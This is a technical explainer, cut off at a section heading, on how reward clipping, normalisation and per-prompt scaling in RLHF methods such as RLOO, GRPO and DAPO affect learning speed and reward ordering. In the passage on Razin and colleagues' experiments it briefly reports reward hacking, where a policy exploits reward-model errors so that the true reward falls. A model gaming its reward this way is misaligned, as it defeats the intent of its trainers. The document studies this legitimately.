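Clipping replaces every score above a ceiling with the ceiling and every score below a floor with the floor. It never reverses the order of two answers, but it ties answers whose scores are beyond the same limit. If engineers clip the eight scaled scores to between −1 and 1, the best two answers to the first prompt both score 1, and the worst two answers to the second both score −1.

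Clipping raw scores can do more damage. NVIDIA's *nemo_rl.algorithms.grpo*, a documentation page for the NeMo RL library, describes an optional step that clips rewards to an interval, 0 to 1 by default, and then maps them linearly to a new range. The default clipping leaves pass-or-fail marks of 0 or 1 unchanged, but it would turn the eight raw scores into 1 for all four answers to the first prompt and 0 for all four answers to the second.

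This is a true collapse because the reward is constant within each prompt. It doesn't show in the total variance, which is still 0.25 across the eight clipped scores. NVIDIA leaves the step off by default, so the collapse would happen only if someone turned it on for an unbounded reward model without changing the interval.

Clipping was already standard for Atari games, where it limited each reward to between −1 and 1. In one test, Christiano and colleagues trained the predictor on true rewards instead of comparisons. They note that, because of clipping, the predictor effectively learned only whether a reward was positive or negative. They considered clipping unsuitable for the robotics tasks, where the relative size of rewards matters.

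Giving some answers a fixed score can reverse the order as well as create ties. In the code that Hugging Face reproduced, any answer without a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens received a score of −1, so all such answers tied, however much their quality differed. But −1 isn't especially low on a scale with mean 0 and variance 1, and an answer that contained the full stop but scored −1.5 would rank below one that didn't contain it. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 16% of the original model's answers would fall below −1.

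### When the statistics change during training

The proof compares two answers whose rewards are normalised with the same mean m and standard deviation s. Many training runs recompute m and s, so rewards normalised at different times are not comparable.

Suppose that early in training an answer scores 1.0 in a batch with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so its scaled score is 1.0. Later, the policy produces a better answer that scores 1.5, but the batch mean has risen to 1.4. With the same standard deviation, the better answer's scaled score is 0.1. If the standard deviation stays the same, a better answer produced later gets a lower scaled score whenever the mean has risen by more than the gap between the two raw scores.

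Even two answers to the same prompt can switch order if the code updates a running mean after every answer. An answer that scores 1.0 when the running mean is 0 gets a scaled score of 1.0. If the mean then rises to 0.2, a second answer that scores 1.1 gets only 0.9. Updating the statistics once per batch and applying the same values to the whole batch prevents this.

A reversal across time can do harm only if the algorithm uses old and new scores together. An algorithm that learns from stored experience may compare them directly, whereas one that discards each batch after updating the policy does not. Ibarz and colleagues trained their agent on a large store of past steps, but they did not store rewards. The current reward model scored each step when the agent needed it, so old and new steps were on the same scale.

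The critic is harder to protect because it learned to predict reward on the old scale. It has to relearn those predictions after each reset.

Recomputing the mean and standard deviation for each batch can also make an informative reward look constant on a plot. The average scaled reward is then zero in every batch, however much the policy improves, so engineers need to plot the raw scores to see progress.

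*Reward Model reward value range*, a discussion on Hugging Face's forum, warns against a related method, rescaling each batch so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This keeps the order within a batch but makes scores incomparable across prompts and over time. A single extreme score can also push the others close together. If nine answers score between 0 and 1 and a tenth scores 100, the nine end up between 0 and 0.01. The discussion recommends using a running mean and standard deviation instead, which change more slowly but can still drift.

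### When episodes differ in length

In games and robotics, an agent typically receives a reward at every step and tries to maximise the total. Subtracting m from each step's reward lowers the total for an episode of T steps by m × T, so longer episodes lose more.

Suppose one episode lasts ten steps with a reward of 0.2 each, for a total of 2.0, and another lasts two steps with 0.6 each, for a total of 1.2. The longer episode is better. If the mean reward per step in the training data is 0.4, subtracting it changes the totals:

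| | Ten steps at 0.2 | Two steps at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Total before subtraction | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Reward per step after subtraction | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total after subtraction | −2.0 | 0.4 |

The shorter episode now has the higher total. In this example, subtracting any mean above 0.1 reverses the order, because the longer episode has eight more steps and was ahead by only 0.8. Dividing by a standard deviation afterwards doesn't change the order again, since it shrinks both totals by the same factor.

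If all episodes have the same length, subtracting the mean changes every total by the same amount, so the order stays the same. Christiano and colleagues removed variable-length episodes from their experiments, but for a different reason. They wanted human feedback to be the agent's only guidance, and the agent could have learned about the task from when episodes ended, for example if an episode ended when a robot fell over. In the robotics tasks, they replaced these endings with penalties. In the Atari games, they hid the endings from the agent, which turned play into one continuous episode.

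The comparisons could not have determined the right level for the reward anyway. People compared clips of equal length, so adding 0.4 to the reward at every step would leave the predicted choices unchanged, as a prompt offset does. But if episodes can end early, that constant affects whether the agent prefers to continue or stop.

Standard RLHF for language models avoids this problem because the reward model scores each answer once, so normalising subtracts the mean only once, regardless of the answer's length. The problem returns when a reward model scores parts of an answer separately.

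### Rewards for parts of an answer

Yin and colleagues trained a reward model to score short segments of text, typically a few words long. They started a new segment wherever the language model was especially uncertain about the next token. They then used PPO to maximise the sum of the segment scores.

Normalising all segments with one mean and one standard deviation worked badly. Answers often open with a greeting or another phrase that carries little information, and the reward model gave these openings relatively low scores. Subtracting the global mean made these scores strongly negative, which discouraged the policy from writing such openings. Yin and colleagues call the result an "impolite LM".

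Their solution was to make the mean and standard deviation depend on a segment's position. They scored segments from a random sample of 60,000 data points in a preference dataset, then fitted two equations:

Mean(p) = a × log(p) + b

Std(p) = c × log(p) + d

Here p is the segment's position as a fraction of the answer, so the last segment has p = 1. The method subtracts the mean predicted for that position from the segment's score and divides the result by the predicted standard deviation, so a typical greeting at the start of an answer scores about zero.

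They compared this with three simpler choices, using a language model with 3.8 billion parameters. On all three benchmarks, another language model judged the answers, and the AlpacaEval figures include a correction for length:

| Statistics used for scaling | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 19.64% | 29.9% | 7.25 |
| All segments | 17.34% | 31.3% | 7.14 |
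| Last segments only | 20.30% | 29.2% | 7.10 |
| Adjusted for position | 31.05% | 34.0% | 7.65 |

Adjusting for position gave the best result on every benchmark. Ordinary training, with one reward for the whole answer, reached 27.05% on AlpacaEval 2.0. Segment rewards scored lower than that unless the scaling took position into account. The evidence that global scaling itself does harm is weaker, because it lowered two scores and raised the third compared with no scaling.

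The successful method doesn't preserve the order of the totals either. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 for early segments and 1 for late ones. One answer has segment scores of 1.0 and 0, and another has 0 and 0.8, so the first has the higher total before scaling. Subtracting a mean for each position affects both totals equally because the answers have the same number of segments. But dividing by the standard deviations changes the totals to 0.5 and 0.8, which puts the second answer ahead.

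The original totals may not have been worth preserving. Yin and colleagues trained the reward model to predict human choices from the average segment score, but PPO maximised the sum. If the two episodes above were answers, one with ten segments at 0.2 and the other with two at 0.6, the average would favour the shorter answer and the sum would favour the longer one. Subtracting 0.4 from each segment makes the sum favour the shorter answer too, in line with what the reward model learned. The comparison of scaling methods doesn't separate this effect from the fairer treatment of openings, so we can't tell from it which produced the improvement.

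## What happens when a reward ranks answers correctly but barely separates them?

The policy learns slowly, because reinforcement learning uses the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. If the gaps disappear, the policy can't learn anything from the reward. Small gaps don't affect methods that only pick the highest-scoring answer.

### Why the policy needs gaps

The simplest kind of policy stores one adjustable number, called a logit, for each answer to a prompt. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities, so raising an answer's logit makes that answer more likely. For answer y, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to its logit is:

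π(y) × (r(y) − average reward)

Here π(y) is the probability of the answer, and the average is over the policy's own answers to the prompt. For the three answers about the sky, with equal probabilities and rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the gradients are 0.33, 0 and −0.33. With rewards of 0.702, 0.701 and 0.700, they are 0.00033, 0 and −0.00033, which point in the same direction but are a thousand times smaller. With a reward of 0.7 for every answer, all three are zero.

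Because of the factor π(y), only reward gaps between likely answers matter much. Suppose a reward model gives 10 to one answer and 0.7 to all others, but the policy produces the better answer only once in a million samples. The gradient on that answer's logit is then only about 0.000009.

Real training estimates the gradient from samples. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), the algorithm in most of the experiments below, samples several answers to a prompt and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the average reward of the other answers from its own. If it samples just two answers, scoring 0.702 and 0.700, their advantages are 0.002 and −0.002. If the reward is constant within the prompt, every advantage from the reward is zero, and only the KL penalty remains, which pulls the policy towards the reference policy.

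### From small gradients to slow learning

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a limit on the gradient for language models, which produce an answer one token at a time. For rewards between −1 and 1, the length of the gradient for one prompt is at most:

6 × L × J × (standard deviation of the reward within the prompt)^(2/3)

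L is the length of the answer in tokens, and J measures how strongly the model's parameters affect its logits. The formula does not include the average reward, so a policy whose answers are all equally bad gets as little gradient as one whose answers are all equally good.

The proof splits the answers by whether their rewards are within a cutoff c of the average. Those within c contribute at most 2LJc to the gradient. By Chebyshev's inequality, the others have a combined probability of at most the variance divided by c², so they contribute at most 4LJ times that bound. Setting c to the cube root of the variance makes the total at most 6LJ times the cube root of the variance, which is the formula above.

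A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that learning is slow, because the gradient might grow quickly. In 2025, Razin and colleagues ruled this out by showing that a low variance can itself grow only slowly. The parameters therefore stay close to their starting values for a while, and the policy's expected reward can't change much. The time t needed to raise the expected reward by a chosen amount satisfies:

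t ≥ C / V^(1/3)

V is the within-prompt variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts. C depends on the chosen rise, the KL coefficient, L and J. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the learned one.

| Fall in within-prompt variance | Rise in the minimum learning time |
|---|---|
| 8 times | 2 times |
| 1,000 times | 10 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 100 times |

The slowdown can be much worse than this minimum. If engineers multiply every reward by 0.001 and train by plain gradient ascent without a KL penalty, every gradient is a thousand times smaller, so the policy follows the same path a thousand times more slowly. The variance falls by a factor of a million, but the bound guarantees only a hundredfold slowdown. For the simple policy with one logit per answer, Razin and colleagues prove a bound that grows as V^(−1/2), which gives the full factor of a thousand.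 The same exponent holds for language models. Their gradient is an average of the rewards' distances from the mean, each multiplied by a vector no longer than 2LJ, so it can't be longer than 2LJ times the standard deviation. The rest of the proof works with this tighter limit.

The theorem assumes exact gradients and vanishingly small steps. In principle, J could also grow during training and make up for the low variance, though Razin and colleagues think their experiments show that this doesn't happen in practice. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that high variance makes learning fast.

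The optimiser matters too. Language model training usually uses Adam, which divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size. If the reward gaps shrink by the same factor on every prompt, Adam can cancel much of the shrinkage, at least until the KL penalty dominates. But Adam can't restore the balance between prompts, because, as Razin and colleagues pointed out in 2023, a prompt with low reward variance still contributes almost nothing compared with the others in its batch.

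They found many such prompts in three of the seven text-generation datasets in the GRUE benchmark, using the older models GPT-2 and T5-base. Rewards for these prompts hardly varied even though the average reward was poor, and reinforcement learning barely improved the answers. Raising the learning rate did not solve the problem, but a short phase of supervised training beforehand helped much more. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the inputs was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it reached after supervised training on all of them. The low variation came mainly from the policy, which produced only answers of similar, low quality.

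### Why accuracy is not enough

A perfectly accurate reward model can have arbitrarily low variance, so it can make training arbitrarily slow. Razin and colleagues construct one whose scores are all in the correct order but lie between 0 and 1/T. The time to reach a given improvement then grows at least in proportion to T.

They compare it with a reward model that gives one good answer a score of 1 and all the others scores close to zero, in the wrong order. With 1,000 possible answers, this model ranks at most 0.2% of pairs correctly. The policy still learns to give the good answer, and how long this takes depends mainly on how likely that answer was at the start.

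This proof covers only the simple policy and requires a weak KL penalty. It also requires the inaccurate model to get something important right, by scoring a good answer far above the rest. When accuracy is measured, that success counts no more than correctly ranking two terrible answers.

### The main experiment

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, an open language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on prompts from the preference dataset UltraFeedback. They used ArmoRM, a high-quality public reward model, in place of true human preferences. They trained reward models on 80% of the data and the policy on the remaining 8,284 prompts.

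They trained five of their reward models on different mixtures of answer pairs from the initial policy and from UltraFeedback. For a sixth, they multiplied ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the policy's training prompts. On those prompts, the sixth model ranked answers in the same order as ArmoRM but gave almost the same reward to every answer to a given prompt.

| Reward | Within-prompt variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
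|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, 75% policy pairs | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Learned, 50% policy pairs | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, 25% policy pairs | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Learned, 0% policy pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy with RLOO, sampling two answers per prompt, and repeated each run three times. The true reward rose much more slowly under the shrunk version of ArmoRM than under less accurate reward models. The model with a variance of 0.630 improved the policy faster early on, even though it misranked about a third of the policy's answer pairs. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward even raised ArmoRM's score faster than training on ArmoRM itself.

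That advantage did not last through longer training on a learned reward, where the true reward levelled off sooner and could then fall. Razin and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which the policy exploits the reward model's errors. Reward models tended to cause it when they were accurate on UltraFeedback's answers but much less accurate on the policy's own. Policies trained on more accurate rewards also typically reached a given true reward while diverging less from the reference policy. Fast early progress under a high-variance reward is therefore a poor predictor of the final true reward in a long run.

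### Why a common scale did not equalise the gaps

Razin and colleagues normalised every reward before comparing them. They sampled ten answers to each of 500 prompts from the initial policy, then computed the mean and standard deviation of each reward model's 5,000 scores. They used these same values throughout policy training and evaluation.

This global scaling set the total variance to about 1 but did not control the share of it within prompts. That share was about 63% for the learned model with the widest gaps and 26% for ArmoRM. In the shrunk version of ArmoRM, half the prompts had almost no within-prompt variance, so the overall average of 0.111 implies about 0.22 on the other half, close to ArmoRM's usual 0.256. The experiment therefore tested a reward that worked almost normally on half the prompts and was nearly constant on the rest. No single multiplier can correct this imbalance,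 but dividing by each prompt's own standard deviation could.

In a separate test with the smaller Pythia-1B, they divided each reward by the square root of its average within-prompt variance, so that all the reward models had the same average variance at the start of training. But the variance measured under the original scaling still predicted how much the learned reward rose, with a correlation of 0.94, as before. The bound depends on the average variance of the reward used in training, which was now equal across the models, so the bound alone doesn't explain the remaining differences.

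Multiplying all the rewards by a constant also left the trends unchanged in preliminary experiments. Razin and colleagues suggest that when gaps are small, sampling noise may dominate the estimated gradient, and multiplication amplifies the noise along with the signal. Adam's rescaling of the gradient may be another reason. Both findings suggest that the distribution of the gaps across prompts, or their size relative to the noise, mattered as well as their average size.

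*Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) treats the spread of rewards within each prompt as something to control for. It notes that RLOO doesn't normalise advantages, so a reward model with a larger spread gives the policy a larger effective learning rate. The paper checks its results by repeating some runs with a separate scale for each reward model.

### How strong is the evidence?

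After one epoch in the main experiment, within-prompt variance correlated at 0.98 with the rise in the reward used for training and at 0.83 with the rise in the true reward. Accuracy on the policy's own answers correlated with them at −0.76 and −0.28, respectively.

These correlations rest on only six reward models. The rank correlation between variance and the rise in true reward was 0.714, and a random ranking of six models would give a correlation at least that high about 7% of the time. The five learned models rank in the same order by accuracy on the policy's answers as by variance, so their ranking can't separate the two explanations. The contrast between the positive correlation for variance and the negative correlations for accuracy therefore depends on the artificially shrunk sixth model.

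The correlation of 0.98 is partly built into the measurement. On a common scale, a reward with wider gaps within prompts rises further when the policy makes the same change. The true reward is a fairer test, and there the other experiments gave weaker results:

| Initial policy and setting | Variance and rise in learned reward | Variance and rise in true reward | Variance plus accuracy and rise in true reward |
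|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B, main experiment | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, supervised on the reward models' data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Pythia-1B, different true reward | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |

The last column uses the average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both kinds of answers. This average predicted the true reward better than variance alone in all four experiments. In the third experiment, the five learned models had similar variances, from 0.685 to 0.755, and Razin and colleagues think this similarity made variance less informative.

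### What changes with another policy, or with GRPO?

Within-prompt variance also depends on the policy, so a reward that works well for training one policy can be almost constant for another. Razin and colleagues prove this with a reward of 1 for a single good answer and −1 for every other answer. This reward is useful only for training a policy that already gives the good answer fairly often.

They also tested four public reward models on several policies. Under RLOO, a different reward model produced the largest average gain in true reward for each of three policies with about a billion parameters. They then repeated these runs with GRPO. For Pythia-1B, the results were:

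| Reward model | Within-prompt variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Rise in its own score | Rise in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM-Gemma-2-2B | 0.405 | 70.0% | 0.296 | 0.131 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 0.528 | 70.0% | 0.229 | 0.067 |
| RM-Tulu-V2-8B | 0.544 | 70.5% | 0.430 | 0.101 |
| RM-Gemma-2B | 0.549 | 63.9% | 0.477 | 0.080 |

The reward model with the lowest variance produced the largest gain in true reward. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and the largest rise in its own score for all three policies, but it never produced the largest gain in true reward. For one Llama policy, the four gains in true reward ranged only from 0.274 to 0.290, which is too close to tell which reward model was best given the variation between runs.

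The GRPO runs therefore support the claim that the best reward model depends on the policy, but they don't show that more variance produces a better policy. They also didn't include the shrunk version of ArmoRM, so they don't show whether GRPO's per-prompt division would have offset the shrinkage.

### When the initial variance misleads

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a policy can sometimes learn faster from a reward with lower initial variance. Suppose a policy gives a bad answer 89% of the time, a mediocre one 10% of the time and an excellent one 1% of the time. The true rewards are 0, 0.8 and 1, so the variance is 0.066. A flawed reward model scores the mediocre answer 0 as well, which lowers the variance to 0.010.

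Under the true reward, the policy first learns to give the mediocre answer, because it is much better than the bad one and much more common than the excellent one. Once the mediocre answer reaches 98% and the others have 1% each, the reward variance is only 0.007, and progress towards the excellent answer is slow. The flawed reward doesn't push the policy towards the mediocre answer first, so the policy learns to give the excellent one directly. Measuring variance only at the start of training would miss this drop, so engineers need to track it throughout.

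Another option is to raise the variance on purpose. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts the rewards in each GRPO group to make their variance as large as possible while preserving their mean and order and staying within the allowed range. If ties count as keeping the order, scores of 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 in a range from 0 to 1 become 1, 1, 0 and 0. This raises the variance from 0.025 to 0.25, but the rewards no longer distinguish the best two answers from each other, or the worst two.

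### When the ordering is enough

Best-of-N sampling avoids the problem of small gaps. It draws N answers from a fixed policy, scores them and returns the highest-scoring one. Scores of 0.702, 0.701 and 0.700 therefore lead to the same choice as scores of 2, 1 and 0. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method, however small the gaps between its scores, as long as rounding doesn't make scores equal.

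The same reward model can therefore be excellent for choosing answers and poor for training a policy. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found a similar difference in practice. Its scores strongly predicted how well reward models performed in best-of-N sampling. RLHF results also depended on whether the reward model and the policy came from the same model lineage, which a ranking of reward models alone doesn't capture.

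## What happens when each prompt's rewards are scaled separately?

Scaling each prompt's rewards separately gives about the same spread of scaled rewards to every prompt whose rewards differ by more than a tiny amount. This can help when the reward model ranks answers correctly but barely separates them, though not when it gives every answer the same reward. When the rewards differ mainly because of the reward model's errors, scaling gives those errors as much influence as real differences on other prompts.

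Most experiments on this question use automatic checkers, which test whether an answer is right, rather than reward models trained on human comparisons. The scaling arithmetic is the same for both, but some remedies work only with a checker.

### How GRPO scales a group of answers

GRPO computes each answer's advantage from the rewards of its group, the answers sampled for the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

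Here ε is a small positive constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative advantages less likely.

Suppose a policy gives eight answers to a maths problem, and a checker gives 1 to the only correct answer and 0 to the rest. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.331. The correct answer's advantage is 0.875/0.331, or about 2.65, and each wrong answer's is −0.125/0.331, or about −0.38. Other numbers of correct answers give:

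| Correct answers out of eight | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

The rarer outcome gets the larger advantage. (Some code computes the standard deviation with n − 1 instead of n, which changes 2.65 and −0.38 to 2.47 and −0.35.) The level and scale of the rewards hardly matter. For example, *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open-source training system from ByteDance and its university partners, uses rewards of 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, which gives the same advantages.

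### How small can the gaps get?

With ε at 0.0001, the healthy rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for the answers about the sky become advantages of 1.22, 0 and −1.22. The rewards with tiny gaps, 0.702, 0.701 and 0.700, become 1.09, 0 and −1.09. Making the gaps between rewards a thousand times smaller therefore shrinks the advantages by only 11%.

As with RLOO, equal rewards give every answer an advantage of zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) points out that the formula without ε is undefined in this case, and that standard implementations set the advantages to zero.

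Between these cases, a group with standard deviation s before scaling has a standard deviation of s/(s + ε) afterwards:

| Standard deviation before scaling | After scaling, with ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.91 |
| 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| 0.00001 | 0.09 |
| 0.000001 | 0.01 |

Scaling therefore restores small reward gaps almost completely unless they are close to ε. Razin and colleagues' shrunken version of ArmoRM would have had a typical reward standard deviation of about 0.0005 on the affected prompts, and GRPO would have raised this to about 0.83. That should also cancel most of the slowdown that the learning-time bound predicts.

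This works only if the small gaps are accurate. In bfloat16, values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0039 apart. If the reward model outputs its scores in this format, 0.702 rounds to 0.7031, while 0.701 and 0.700 both round to 0.6992. GRPO then gives advantages of 1.34, −0.67 and −0.67. Rounding has made the second and third answers tie, but the scaled scores are spread about as widely as before, so the problem is easy to miss.

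### When the differences are mostly errors

Suppose the true quality of the answers to a prompt has standard deviation τ, and the reward model adds independent errors with standard deviation ν. The variance of the reward is then τ² + ν², and its covariance with true quality is τ². Its correlation with true quality is:

τ / √(τ² + ν²)

Subtracting a mean and dividing by a positive number don't change a correlation, so the formula also holds for the scaled reward. With ν fixed at 0.5:

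| True standard deviation τ | Reward's standard deviation before scaling | After scaling | Correlation with true quality | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1 | 0.89 | 85% |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.45 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The last column assumes that quality and errors are both normally distributed. In the bottom row, the reward has unit variance but contains no information about quality.

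Scaling gives the unreliable prompt's errors more weight. Before scaling, the rewards in the first row vary about twice as much as those in the fourth, so the first row's more reliable prompt has more influence on the policy. After scaling, both prompts have the same influence. Leaving out the division would cut the unreliable prompt's relative influence by about half, but the errors would remain.

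The table assumes that errors stay the same size when true differences shrink. If τ and ν both fell by a factor of a thousand, the correlation would stay at 0.89, and scaling would be correct. The case for scaling the shrunken ArmoRM scores is even clearer, because they have no errors by that experiment's standard. A small standard deviation can therefore come from an accurate reward on a compressed scale or from answers of nearly equal quality. Dividing by it helps in the first case but amplifies errors in the second.

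The ranking can become less reliable during training if τ falls, as it tends to when a policy's answers become more alike, and the errors don't shrink as well. The scaled rewards still have a variance of one, so engineers need to log the standard deviation before scaling to notice the change. Subtracting the KL penalty from the rewards before scaling adds another source of variation, which, according to *ARES* (2025), makes the advantages noisier.

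### What the policy no longer learns about different prompts

Dividing rewards by each prompt's standard deviation removes information about how much the answers differ. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 2.20 means that 90% of people prefer the better answer, and a gap of 0.20 means that 55% do. In groups of two answers, GRPO turns both gaps into advantages of 1 and −1, so it pushes the policy equally hard towards the better answer in both cases. Larger groups preserve the relative sizes of the gaps between answers to the same prompt, but not their absolute sizes.

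With a checker, the division also changes how much each prompt counts according to its difficulty. Let p be the share of the policy's answers that are correct. Without division, the average update from a large group follows the gradient of p, so training maximises the average success rate. With division, the update is:

gradient of p / √(p(1 − p))

This multiplies the gradient by 2 when p is 50% and by about 10 when p is 1%. In effect, the policy maximises 2 × arcsin(√p) instead of p, which puts more weight on very hard and very easy problems. Whether that is desirable depends on whether engineers care more about the average success rate or about progress on problems the policy rarely solves.

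### Dropping groups with equal rewards

With a checker, equal rewards are common. If each answer is correct with probability p, the chance that a group of G answers is all correct or all wrong is:

p^G + (1 − p)^G

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AMDKernelVault*, trained a language model to write kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. They apply this formula to a typical early success rate of 6% and groups of eight, which gives about 61% of groups producing no gradient. They conclude that over 60% of training batches produce no gradient, but a batch contains many groups. In one of their two training set-ups it has 64 prompts, so some of them would almost certainly produce a gradient.

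The true share of tied groups would probably be higher than 61%, because prompts differ in difficulty. If half the prompts had a success rate of 12% and the other half had 0%, the average would still be 6%, but about 68% of groups would tie.

DAPO samples extra prompts, drops the groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and continues until the batch is full. At a 61% tie rate, filling a batch of 512 prompts would require sampling about 1,300. *DAPO* argues that this need not slow training, because a few very long answers usually take up most of the generation time.

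The report trained Qwen2.5-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, on maths problems with 16 answers per prompt. It measured average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, after adding each change to the method:

| Method | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring answers cut off for length | 36% |
| + a higher limit on probability increases | 38% |
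| + a gradual penalty for long answers | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + dropping tied groups | 50% |

Dropping tied groups gave the largest single gain, but it was the last change added, so the table doesn't show how much it would help on its own. It also let the policy train on more useful groups per step, which could explain the gain even if the tied groups were harmless.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this filter mostly discards the hardest and easiest prompts, which biases training towards problems of medium difficulty. It proposes sampling more answers to hard prompts instead. For a problem that the policy solves 1% of the time, sampling 128 answers instead of 16 raises the chance of getting at least one correct answer from 15% to 72%.

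*Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025) makes sampling more random, depending on a prompt's history, so that prompts whose rewards have stopped varying might produce varied rewards again. It reports better average and majority-vote accuracy on mathematics benchmarks. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's filter, so it recovers nothing from the groups the filter drops, but it amplifies the advantages of rare correct answers in the groups that remain.

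### Learning from groups with equal rewards

When the checker marks all eight answers in a group correct, GRPO loses that information by subtracting the mean. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le et al., 2026) restores it with a method called RL-ZVP, which rewards the answers in all-correct groups and penalises those in all-wrong groups. RL-ZVP adjusts the strength for each token according to the policy's entropy, which measures how uncertain the policy was at that point. Across six mathematics benchmarks, it improved accuracy over GRPO by up to 8.61 percentage points, and it also did better than methods that drop the tied groups.

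*Beyond Entropy* (2026) criticises this use of entropy because a policy can be uncertain at tokens that lead to a correct answer and at tokens that lead to a mistake. A larger advantage at uncertain tokens might therefore reinforce confusion. The paper instead uses a measure of disagreement at each token, which it argues tracks correctness. When trained only on tied groups, this method beat RL-ZVP by 3.2% on average.

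Another approach, used in *Distill Where You Fail* (2026), is to train the policy on a stronger model's correct answers when all of the policy's own answers are wrong. This has the same effect as giving every token in the stronger model's answer an advantage of 1. It gives the policy a correct answer to learn from, which penalising eight wrong answers would not do. According to *EP-GRPO* (2026), finding a principled signal for tied groups without outside computation is an open problem.

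To apply RL-ZVP to a reward model trained on comparisons, engineers would first have to establish what a good score is for each prompt, because the model's scores have no fixed zero. If all eight answers to a prompt score 0.7, they might all be excellent or all be terrible, since comparisons don't determine the prompt's offset.

Adding a second reward can also break ties, but scaling makes its influence hard to control. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) combines accuracy and diversity:

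reward = δ × accuracy + (1 − δ) × diversity

If all the answers are equally accurate, only diversity varies, and the variance of the total reward is (1 − δ)² times the variance of diversity. The paper uses this to show that learning can continue. But GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the factor 1 − δ. Even with a weight of 1%, diversity alone determines the update, at close to full strength unless ε is large compared with the standard deviation. So if all eight answers are wrong, the policy learns to prefer the more unusual ones.

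### Leaving out the division

Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, keeps the relative sizes of the reward gaps on different prompts, so nearly tied answers have little effect. It also loses the benefit of division when rewards are accurate but the gaps between them are tiny, as with the scores for the answers about the sky.

Liu, Huang and colleagues' kernel-writing task shows why division can be risky. A kernel earns 0.4 for compiling, another 1.0 for giving correct results, and a bonus of up to 1.5 for speed. Suppose all eight kernels in a group are correct and equally fast, but a timing error makes one look 5% faster than the reference program. Its speed bonus is about 0.0019, so it scores 1.4019 while the others score 1.4. Compare this with a group in which one kernel is correct and the other seven don't compile:

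| What sets the best kernel apart | Advantage with division | Advantage without division |
|---|---|---|
| A 5% timing error | 2.28 | 0.0016 |
| The only correct kernel | 2.65 | 1.23 |

Division makes the timing error count almost as much as writing the only correct program, which would otherwise count about 750 times as much.

Liu, Huang and colleagues say that training collapsed with ordinary GRPO scaling, which divides by each group's standard deviation, and that removing the division solved the problem. They attribute the collapse to groups with small but non-zero standard deviations, where the division produced large, unstable updates. Training without the division can work, since their final model wrote correct kernels for 33.2% of the tasks in one benchmark, up from 10.3% before reinforcement learning.

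The evidence that division caused the collapse is weaker. The paper's measured ablations test other parts of the method, and it compares training with and without division only in a table of qualitative observations. The table lists advantages of about 0.00000001 with division and 0.5 without it. Division can't explain this difference for the same group of answers. The rewards range from 0 to 2.9, so their standard deviation can't exceed 1.45, and dividing by it can shrink an advantage by at most about a third. Advantages that small look more like the result of tied rewards, which would produce no signal even without division.

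An experiment with two rewards points the other way. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to use software tools, with one reward for correct tool calls and another for the correct format. They ran each method five times:

| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.88% | 4.74% |
| GRPO | 30.18% | 76.33% |
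| GRPO without division | 29.26% | 0% |
| GDPO, their method | 32.81% | 80.66% |

Without division, the model never produced the correct format. This may be because the correctness reward ranges from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. In groups where all the answers were equally correct, division would have scaled up the differences in format to match the reward differences in other groups. Without it, these groups had much less influence than those in which correctness varied. Liu, Dong and colleagues don't test this explanation, and their result might not apply to tasks with a single reward.

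### Scaling several rewards together or separately

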